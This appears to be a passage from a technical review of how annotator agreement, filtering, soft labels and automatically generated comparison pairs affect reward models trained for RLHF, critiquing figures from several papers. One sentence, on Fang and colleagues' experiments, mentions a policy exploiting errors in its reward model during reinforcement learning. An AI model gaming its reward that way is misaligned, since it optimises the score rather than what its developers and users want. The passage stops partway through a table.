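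Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released a second set of labels for the HelpSteer2 responses. Three to five annotators had rated the two responses to each prompt separately, then compared them directly on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They could not choose zero, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Their agreement on direction and strength was 0.489, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

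The team then filtered the pairs by averaging the three labels closest to one another for each pair and rounding the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three labels spanned more than two points, and then the 22% whose rounded average was zero. For example, a pair labelled −1, −1 and 1 averages −0.33, so it would be dropped even though two of the three annotators preferred response 1. The filter left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original set.

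Together, these steps keep a pair exactly when its three closest labels all favour the same response. If the three labels favour different responses, they span at most two points only when each is −1 or 1. Their average is then a third of a point from zero, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. Three labels that favour the same response never span more than two points, and their average never rounds to zero.

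A pair can stay in the dataset even if two of its five annotators prefer the other response. For example, a pair labelled −2, −1, 1, 1 and 1 is kept as a slight preference for response 2, because the three closest labels are all 1. Removing outlying labels and pairs with wide spreads raised kappa to 0.843, and then removing zeros raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues take this rise as a sign of reliable data, but kappa would have risen even with random labels, because the calculation leaves out the ones that agreed least.

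The filter also removes both near-ties and mild differences in taste, while keeping pairs with a slight but unanimous preference. Such preferences are common. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators who had to choose between them still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Developers who build comparisons from separate ratings and discard pairs with equal ratings lose these preferences.

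Wang and colleagues did find stated strength useful in training. They multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by its stated strength, from 1 to 3, which has the same effect as repeating pairs with stronger preferences. The resulting reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 both for the ordinary loss and for a loss that requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences. After further changes, their best reward model reached 94.1, the highest score at the time. All these models were trained on filtered pairs, so the scores don't show whether the filter helped.

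### Whether stated strength predicts agreement

If strong preferences are more reproducible, a developer could use one annotator's stated strength in place of several votes. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested that premise on HelpSteer3, which uses the same scale. They withheld one annotator's label at a time. If at least two labels remained and all of them favoured the same response, they recorded the average strength of the remaining labels and checked whether the withheld label agreed.

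| Average strength of the other labels | Mean | Withheld votes | Prompts | Agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.23 | 3,236 | 1,390 | 96.35% (95.65–96.95) |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.00 | 1,864 | 1,070 | 100% (99.79–100) |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2.80 | 2,065 | 894 | 100% (99.81–100) |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest preferences than for the weakest. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures apply only where the other annotators already agree.

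The counts suggest a more serious problem. Of the 2,467 pairs in the analysis, 2,349 (95%) were unanimous, compared with 58% of the research-report pairs. We can work this out from the number of withheld votes in the table. A pair with three unanimous labels contributes three withheld votes, while a pair that splits two to one contributes only the dissenter's, because withholding either of the other labels leaves two people who disagree. The table contains 7,165 votes, of which 118 are dissenting, so the other 7,047 come from 2,349 unanimous pairs.

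The labels agree so often that they were probably filtered before release. If the filter allowed a spread of at most two points, as Wang and colleagues' did, the only possible split is between labels of −1 and 1. Stronger labels would then show 100% agreement, whatever the annotators originally thought. The audit therefore provides little evidence that strength predicts agreement in unfiltered data.

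*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of whether people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of pairs (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those marked "slightly better".

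The difference is in the expected direction, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, even before accounting for there being only ten participants. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. Even if slight preferences are less reliable, they may be worth including. A repeat rate of 58.6% would result if people made their usual choice 71% of the time, and labels of that quality are still informative. In the Reddit summarisation work, discarding low-confidence labels generally made the reward model worse.

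The participants agreed with themselves about as often as the experts on research reports agreed with each other. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the similar rates are a reason to doubt that most disagreement comes from stable differences in taste. Some may come from people's own choices changing from one day to the next.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't record a preference the annotator already had. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start with survey research by Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question twice, months apart. Respondents often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists have also found that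 people construct preferences on the spot, so someone may choose A over B but rate B higher.

From this, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of label: non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them; preferences constructed during the task; artefacts of a confusing task or careless reading; and genuine preferences. They argue that better methods of combining labels can't recover a preference that annotators never had. They accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses are usually genuine, and worry most about judgments of values.

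Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses. When the same person rated two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. Of 44 such cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same, the team attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

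The 57% figure covers only the 44 cases, which the team selected for their inconsistency, so it is not the share of non-attitudes among all labels. The team also relied on content to classify the cases, counting unstable ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes and unstable ratings of a political answer as constructed preferences. These are also ratings of single responses, whereas Bradley–Terry training uses only how two responses rank against each other. Someone in a more generous mood may raise every score by 30 points and still rank any two responses the same way.

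The retest figures set an upper limit on how common non-attitudes are among comparisons. If we ignore ties, someone who chooses at random repeats the choice half the time. At most 64% of the 75 choices can therefore have been random, and only if participants repeated all the others. The limit is 52% for "much better" choices and 83% for "slightly better" ones. For the research reports, the share of unanimous pairs implies that experts chose at random on at most 56% of pairs.

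But the same figures could arise without any coin tosses. If people had a weak preference on every pair and followed it 80% of the time, the repeat rate would also be 68%. More repetitions would hardly help to distinguish the two explanations. With four judgments of each pair, people would give the same answer every time on 44% of pairs if some choices were coin tosses and the rest were fixed, and on 41% if all preferences were weak.

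A stronger reason for concern is that inconsistency can skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This kind of noise doesn't average out, but removing it gives more weight to people who see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such filtering on reward models is an open question.

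### Measures for datasets without repeated labels

Many public datasets have only one label per pair, which rules out most of these audits. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) propose three measures to use instead, covering scale, label noise and information content. They trained reward models on four public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF.

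The measure of scale is how much accuracy improves when the training set doubles. SafeRLHF gained most, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, extra data often did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

The noise measure is the share of peak accuracy that a reward model keeps after the researchers swap the winner and loser in 30% of its training pairs.

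| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| 7 billion, chat version | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen, Sharma and Qin describe all four datasets as extremely robust to noise. But measuring the share of peak accuracy that a reward model retains overstates robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that had learned nothing would still retain 71% of it.

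Some robustness remains because flipping 30% of labels at random turns a vote share of 90% into 66%, which shrinks the score gap from 2.2 to 0.7 but preserves the order of the two responses. Consistent with this, the team found that predicted vote shares moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. For pairs near an even split, flipping 30% of labels leaves about 16% of the Fisher information, equivalent to halving the dataset about 2.6 times. At the rates of improvement reported for SafeRLHF, that would reduce accuracy by roughly 6–12%, and the observed losses were 6–15%.

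Deleting pairs only to remove random errors is therefore unlikely to help much. The researchers flipped labels without regard to content, so the result doesn't extend to contested pairs in general. Annotators' disagreements about length or refusals follow a pattern, which a reward model can learn.

The team labelled a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its two responses was below 0.8. For the 350-million-parameter model, training on these pairs often worked better than training on a random sample of the same size. For models with a billion parameters or more, it made little difference.

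Testing whether contested or unanimous pairs improve a reward model requires comparing models trained with and without them. An audit of annotator agreement cannot show this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for unanimous and conflicting labels.

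## Experiments that sample comparisons by annotator agreement

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether agreement is a good basis for choosing pairs. They took the Reddit summary comparisons that more than one annotator had labelled and drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs:

- a highest-agreement set, favouring pairs with many annotators and near-unanimous votes
- a lowest-agreement set, favouring pairs with many annotators and evenly split votes
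- a spread set, covering the range of agreement in the original data
- a random set.

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of the four sets and tested the models on 1,267 other pairs chosen at random. The model trained on the spread set reached the highest accuracy and improved fastest. The lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor plot the accuracies as curves but don't list the values.

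Favouring pairs with many annotators makes the two extreme sets more meaningful. Two annotators often disagree even when most people prefer the same response, so sorting pairs by two votes would mostly sort them by chance. When 22 annotators all agree, the true share of people who prefer that response is very probably above 87%. That range includes the 92% at which a label is most informative about a single feature, so it isn't surprising that the highest-agreement set also trained a reasonably good model.

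The poor result for the lowest-agreement set suggests that many of its pairs were near-ties, like the two road-trip summaries, rather than informative trade-offs between qualities. The set was also small for such noisy labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and this set was close to that size. A larger set of low-agreement pairs might have given better results.

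### Correlations with expert ratings

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts rated coherence (structure and organisation), consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content). The table gives Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, for each model's most accurate checkpoint. The table also includes ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or longest word sequence (ROUGE-L) that a summary shares with a human-written one. The last column is the mean of the other four.

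| Training set or measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
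| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The spread set does best on coherence and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly. But its correlation with factual consistency is less than half that of the highest-agreement set, and lower than that of ROUGE-2. At an earlier checkpoint, this correlation is also much lower for the spread set (0.22) than for the highest-agreement set (0.72). A developer who cared equally about all four qualities would have done best with the random set.

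Gooding and Mansoor warn that reward models trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. The consistency result does not fit this warning well, because factual consistency is not a superficial quality. But ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, reaches 0.59 on consistency, so a reward model could predict these ratings without checking any facts.

The precision of the correlations is also unclear, because the paper doesn't state how many items they cover. If they are based on ranking 20 summarisation systems by average score, rather than hundreds of individual summaries, each would have a standard error of about 0.16 if there were no true relationship. The spread set's 0.07 lead over the random set on coherence could then easily be due to chance, though its 0.40 deficit to the highest-agreement set on consistency would be harder to explain by chance.

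### Effects on a trained summariser

The team then used each reward model to train T5-small, a small language model, with reinforcement learning to summarise Reddit posts. They scored its summaries of held-out posts with ROUGE. The spread set gave the highest scores on all three ROUGE measures before overfitting began, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set produced no improvement in ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L, even though its reward model was reasonably accurate.

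ROUGE is a weak final measure for this experiment. The table shows that three of the four reward models it was used to judge track expert ratings of coherence and relevance better than any version of ROUGE does. ROUGE also scores a summary by its similarity to the one a person wrote, whereas the reward models learned which summaries annotators preferred. Human ratings of the trained summariser's output would have been more convincing.

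### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment covers one task and one dataset, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. With 1,267 test pairs and an accuracy of around 70%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. Testing the four models on the same pairs makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but differences between training runs add further error. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set appears in nearly every measure and is probably real, but the ranking of the spread set above the random set is much less certain.

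Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that those two sets have similar distributions of agreement, because relatively few pairs had repeated labels. The experiment in effect compares two fairly ordinary samples with two extreme ones, so it is stronger evidence against filtering for high or low agreement than for measuring agreement to balance a sample. A developer who samples at random gets a range of agreement without paying for repeated labels.

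The test set may also have favoured the ordinary samples, because it too was drawn at random and so had a similar mix of clear and contested pairs. On evenly split pairs, every reward model scores about 50% on average, which shrinks the measured differences between models. A separate accuracy figure for the pairs on which most annotators agreed would have helped.

The team attributes the spread set's success to "curriculum-like" learning from both easy and hard examples. A curriculum usually orders examples from easy to hard, but the experiment didn't vary their order. A simpler explanation is that the spread set covered more kinds of difference between summaries.

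### A proposal for synthetic comparisons

Based on these results, Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers of synthetic datasets could deliberately generate pairs with a wide quality gap, label them automatically and reserve annotators for subtler pairs. Annotators tend to agree when the gap is wide. They compare the pairs to fruit on a tree. Summaries with bad grammar hang lowest because anyone can label them with confidence, tone and conciseness are higher up, and factual correctness is at the top, where human labels are most useful. Somewhat at odds with this, they also suggest generating comparisons automatically to target factuality.

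People labelled the pairs in all four sets, so the experiment didn't test the proposal. The pairs that annotators would still label under the proposal resemble the lowest-agreement set, which trained the worst reward model when used alone. The proposal therefore depends on the easy pairs making up for what the subtle ones lack. The spread set's success is compatible with this, but training on a mixture of the highest- and lowest-agreement sets, which the team didn't do, would have been a closer test.

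Generated pairs may also be poor substitutes for natural pairs with high agreement. In the Reddit pair about the married man, the losing summary lost because of its content. If a developer instead creates pairs by adding grammatical errors to one summary, annotators would agree on them just as often, but a reward model trained on them would learn mainly about grammar.

The savings are also smaller than they look if the developer wants to know which response most people prefer on each subtle pair. The majority of three votes identifies that response 90% of the time when 80% of people prefer it, but the same reliability takes about 40 votes when only 60% do. The developer would usually get more from the same budget by collecting single labels on more pairs.

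### Unanimous pairs or single labels

*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta developed its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and includes an experiment on whether single labels are good enough. The researchers took pairs of responses from real user conversations and asked three annotators which response in each pair was more engaging. They built three training sets from these labels. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second contained every pair with all its labels, including conflicting ones. The third contained every pair once, with the label of one annotator chosen at random.

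They trained two kinds of model on each set, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model is an ordinary reward model that scores each response separately, while the pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which is preferred. The test sets contained either pairs with a single randomly chosen label or only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

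| Training data | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, not trained on these pairs | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label per pair | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

The baseline scores well above 50%, so it was presumably an existing model that had already learned from other preference data. On the unanimous test pairs, training added about 4 points for the pointwise model and 5 to 6 for the pairwise model. The choice of training set made little difference, at most 0.8 points. The report gives neither the number of pairs nor confidence intervals for this experiment, so differences that small aren't enough to rank the training sets.

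On the single-label test, training the pointwise model seemed to achieve almost nothing. Meta's researchers conclude that single labels are too noisy for measuring progress, though adequate for training. We can estimate how much contested pairs dilute the result. Suppose a reward model is right on 71% of unanimous pairs and no better than chance on the rest. An overall accuracy of 60% then requires a share u of unanimous pairs such that

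0.71u + 0.50(1 − u) = 0.60,

which gives u = 48%. The other rows of the table, or a slightly better accuracy on split pairs, give values from about a third to just over a half. An improvement of 4 points on unanimous pairs would therefore appear as only 1 to 2 points on the single-label test, which is easy to lose in sampling error.

By the same estimate, a developer with 300 labels can label 300 pairs once each, or label 100 pairs three times each and keep perhaps 33 to 50 unanimous pairs. Meta's unanimous set gave no clear advantage, even on unanimous test pairs, where an advantage should have been most likely. It also did no clear harm, though it probably contained half as many pairs or fewer. A developer who already has repeated labels can therefore filter or not, but buying repeated labels in order to filter looks like poor value.

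The set with all the labels did no better than the set with one label per pair, although it had three times as many labels. According to the Fisher calculation, the extra labels should have been about as useful as extra pairs of the same kind. Perhaps the amount of labelled data was no longer the main limit on accuracy, which would also explain why the smaller unanimous set did so well.

The researchers caution that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. They didn't test this, but the highest-agreement set in the Gooding and Mansoor experiment correlated strongly with factual consistency, which fits the suggestion. Even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three annotators who don't check a claim can all prefer the response that gets it wrong.

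When teaching its chatbots to send images, Meta kept only data on which annotators agreed about whether the moment was right for an image and whether the instructions to the image generator reflected the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't compare this rule with a looser one.

### Ranking pairs by agreement

Agreement can also influence training without removing any pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a measure of preference strength and trains the reward model to give wider score gaps to pairs with higher agreement. The method sorts a small group of pairs from strongest to weakest preference and adds an imaginary pair with a gap of zero at the end. It then computes the loss with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from choosing one winner to ranking several items.

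For two pairs with score gaps d₁ and d₂, where annotators agreed more on the pair with gap d₁, the probability of the observed ranking is

P = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1).

Each gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the 1 is e⁰, for the imaginary pair, whose gap is 0. If the reward model gives gaps of d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, P is 0.486 and the loss, −log P, is 0.72. If it gives d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2, P falls to 0.216 and the loss rises to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the two pairs totals 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which preference was stronger. For a single pair, P reduces to e^d / (e^d + 1) = σ(d), the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The method needs only the order of the preferences by strength, so it doesn't require a given level of agreement to correspond to a particular score gap.

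Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref with an 8-billion-parameter model. They chose one of each pair's four annotations at random as the training label and dropped ties. To measure agreement, they counted clear preferences as 1 and slight ones as 0.5, subtracted one response's total from the other's, and divided by four. They also tried ranking pairs by stated strength, by how quickly the annotator answered, and at random. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over 30 runs with different training and test splits, with 95% intervals.

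| Training method | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 52.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 ± 0.9 |
| Ranked by agreement | 55.6 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 0.7 |
| Ranked by stated strength | 53.2 ± 1.2 | 79.2 ± 0.8 |
| Ranked by response time | 47.2 ± 2.0 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |
| Ranked at random | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 76.3 ± 1.1 |

Ranking by agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a gain unlikely to be due to chance given the large number of runs. The improvements were mainly in safety, mathematics, and questions with several equally good answers. Ranking by stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time did no better than a random order, possibly because the recorded times included writing justifications.

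On held-out MultiPref pairs, some of the benefit came from reduced overfitting. A random ranking reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the main Bradley–Terry model, and stopping Bradley–Terry training after two passes through the data instead of three raised its accuracy to 74.2%. But random rankings lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by about 5 points, so the improvement from agreement there must come from the votes themselves.

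The method reached Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But Bradley–Terry used one annotation per pair and the agreement ranking used four, so the method needed about 2.8 times as many annotations. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a proof of concept for a good measure of strength, not as a cheap measure. They didn't test whether spending the same money on new pairs would have helped more.

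Errors in the strength measure can also cancel the benefit. When the team shuffled the agreement scores of half the pairs, the full method, which ranks up to five pairs at a time, performed worse than Bradley–Terry. Ranking only two pairs at a time was more robust, but gave a smaller improvement with unshuffled scores. A developer with two or three votes per pair has a noisier measure of agreement than this experiment used, so the smaller groups would be safer.

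### Soft labels or majority votes

Soft labels are a simpler way to use the votes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested two versions with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and neither made a statistically significant difference. The first used the annotators' average opinion as the target probability and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 0.4 points. The second gave the response that the sampled annotator chose a target probability of 0.5 plus half the agreement score, and raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points.

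In the second version, the target favours the sampled annotator's choice even if that annotator was outvoted three to one. The label also mixes strength of preference with vote share, because four slight preferences for the same response give an agreement score of 0.5 and a target of 75%, the same as three clear preferences against one.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority votes on four datasets. Three have human annotators. In the fourth, PersonalLLM, ten reward models vote on each pair, so its comparisons are synthetic. The table gives the paper's results for 1-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

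| Training data | RewardBench accuracy, soft | RewardBench accuracy, majority | PPE-P accuracy, soft | PPE-P accuracy, majority | PPE-P Brier, soft | PPE-P Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

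Soft labels made the predicted probabilities more realistic on three datasets and no less realistic on the fourth. Their effect on accuracy was inconsistent, and on MultiPref it varied with the size of the reward model. Models trained on majority votes scored higher on RewardBench by 13.9 points at 1 billion parameters and by 4.2 at 3 billion, but at 8 billion, models trained on soft labels scored 3.6 points higher. One soft-label score, 44.7%, is below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that this training run went wrong. Fang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, and differences this large between model sizes are a reason not to rely on any single comparison.

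The team also counted each tie as half a vote for each response, then discarded every pair with an exactly even vote. A majority vote can't label such a pair, but a soft label of 50% trains the reward model to score the two responses equally. The comparison therefore leaves out pairs that are usable only with soft labels.

A single score can't distinguish near-ties from sharply divided opinion, so the team also tested a Gaussian reward model, which, like Zhang and colleagues' model, predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these predictions, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

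They solve this by adding a rough quality rating (low, middle or high) for each response, taken from an existing reward model or an AI judge. With these ratings, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored between 80.7% and 83.1% on RewardBench, compared with 72.6% for soft labels alone. But the existing reward model scored 93.1% on its own, and the two AI judges scored 86.1% and 81.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from adding a strong model's judgments to the dataset rather than from handling disagreement better.

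The team also used 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. In best-of-N sampling with up to 64 responses, soft labels, majority votes and the plain Gaussian model gave similar results. In reinforcement learning, quality fell quickly with the majority-vote and Gaussian models but not with the soft-label model.

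Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, but the scale of the scores may also have contributed. They confirm that majority votes produce wider score gaps than soft labels, and comparisons don't determine the Gaussian model's scale, so both models may have moved the policy further under the same penalty. A developer could check this without new annotation by rescaling each reward model's scores to the same spread before training the policy.

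## Experiments that generate pairs with a built-in winner

Gooding and Mansoor proposed that developers generate the easy pairs in a dataset automatically and save their annotators for the subtle ones. Several teams have generated pairs whose label is known, or very likely, before anyone compares the responses. Depending on the method, the winner is the response to a more favourable instruction, the response with the highest score, a deliberate improvement on the other response, or the response with the less serious error.

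### Opposed prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a language model answer each request twice, for example once with an instruction to be harmless and once with an instruction to be harmful. The response to the first instruction is automatically labelled the winner. Each instruction is a short phrase in brackets just before the model's reply. The two prompts are otherwise nearly identical, so that the responses differ as little as possible in other ways. The team wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines, and used about 40,000 prompts per task.

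They compared this method with an AI judge that labels two responses to the same prompt. Such responses are often about equally good. When a user wanted help to ruin someone's reputation, both responses went along with it, yet the judge gave one a 57.7% chance of being better. About 60% of the judge's labels were even closer to 50%. With this method's opposed prompts, one response warned the user about the consequences and the other encouraged them to go ahead.

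The team trained a reward model on each kind of pair, then used each reward model to train LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning. The table groups the results by the size of the model that produced the pairs. In each test, human raters compared 200 outputs on an eight-point scale, where the two methods' ratings add up to 9. The last two rows give the reward models' accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

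| Measure | 7B, opposed prompts | 7B, AI judge | 30B, opposed prompts | 30B, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| Human rating, helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Human rating, outlines | 5.97 | 3.03 | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 preference, harmlessness | 84.8% | 15.2% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4 preference, helpfulness | 85.4% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
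| GPT-4 preference, outlines | 78.5% | 21.5% | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 52.4% | 35.6% | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 64.4% | 60.6% | 66.7% | 66.2% |

Opposed prompts had a large advantage when the 7B model produced the pairs, but most of it disappeared at 30B. The remaining differences in human ratings are small enough to be due to chance. Harmlessness reward models trained on the AI judge's labels did worse than guessing, and those trained on opposed prompts did only slightly better than guessing.

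Yang and colleagues also kept the opposed responses but had the AI judge relabel them, which separates the label's effect from the text's. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. At 30B, it preferred that policy in only 36% to 55% of cases, and the judge's labels gave better story outlines. Built-in labels were therefore most useful when the model could follow an instruction but couldn't judge the result. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the 30B results are the better guide to what developers should expect now.

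A further problem is that the favoured prompt need not yield the better response. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, point out that sampling is random and that models sometimes misread instructions. They check each pair by calculating how much more probable each response is under the favourable prompt p₊ than under the unfavourable prompt p₋:

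R = log [π(a|p₊) / π(a|p₋)] − log [π(b|p₊) / π(b|p₋)].

Here a is the supposed winner, b the supposed loser, and π the model's probability for a response. If a is 8 times as probable under the favourable prompt and b is twice as probable, R = log 8 − log 2 = 1.39, which supports the label. If b is instead 20 times as probable, R = log 8 − log 20 = −0.92, and the label is probably wrong.

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 models with a version of DPO in which R sets how far the winner should lead. On a safety test, GPT-4 preferred their 7B model to one trained with RLCD in 43% of cases, preferred the RLCD model in 25%, and rated the rest as ties. But RLCD used a different training algorithm, which could account for the whole lead, since the full version of Liu's method beat a version that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO by 42% to 15%. Removing R had a smaller effect (30% to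 17%), while replacing the opposed prompts with identical ones had a larger effect (53% to 24%), which supports the original idea. These are DPO results, so they don't show how much the check would improve a separate reward model.

### The best and worst of many responses

A policy doesn't normally receive instructions to be harmful, so a reward model trained on opposed prompts learns partly from text that it will never have to score. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *West-of-N* by using on-policy responses. They first train a base preference model on human comparisons. For each new prompt, they sample 64 responses from the policy, use the base model to pick the best and worst, and label the best as the winner. They then train the final reward model on equal parts human comparisons and new pairs.

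Their base model compares two responses at a time instead of scoring each one, so the team runs a knockout tournament. The first round pairs 64 responses in 32 matches. The team then runs 31 matches among the winners to find the best response and 31 among the losers to find the worst. This takes 94 matches in total, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016.

To see why this makes labels more reliable, suppose that the true quality scores and the base model's scores are both normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of only 0.5. The quality gap in the table is the winner's true score minus the loser's.

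| Responses sampled | Average estimated gap | Average quality gap | Pairs with the correct winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 79% |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 64 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 97% |

The same base model mislabels a third of random pairs but only about 3% of best-and-worst pairs. With 64 responses, the average quality gap corresponds to a vote share of 91%, close to the level at which a label is most informative about a single feature. If the correlation were 0.9, the average gap would be 4.2 and the vote share 98.5%, so a more accurate base model produces more obvious pairs. Pace and colleagues nevertheless found larger gains with better base models.

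They also prove that the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of sampled responses goes to infinity, where ε is the base model's largest error in predicting a preference probability, across all prompts and pairs. The chosen pair has the highest predicted probability. That prediction can be off by ε, and so can the prediction for the pair it is compared with, so the chosen pair's true probability is within 2ε of the highest available. The last step of the proof, which is in the appendix, takes the highest available probability to be 1.

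That last step assumes that every prompt has a pair of responses on which the preference is certain. If the better response in a prompt's clearest pair would win only 90% of the votes and ε is 0.1, the guarantee is 70% instead of 80%. The uniform error bound is also hard to meet. At ε = 0.25 the guarantee is only 50%, and a base model with 72.5% accuracy, like the one for Reddit summaries, could easily have a larger error than that on some pair. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the method to work but little assurance about any particular dataset.

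The table shows the results for Reddit summaries, with half the human comparisons used as starting data. The win rate is how often a separate preference model preferred the reward model's choice out of 64 responses over a single ordinary response.

| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
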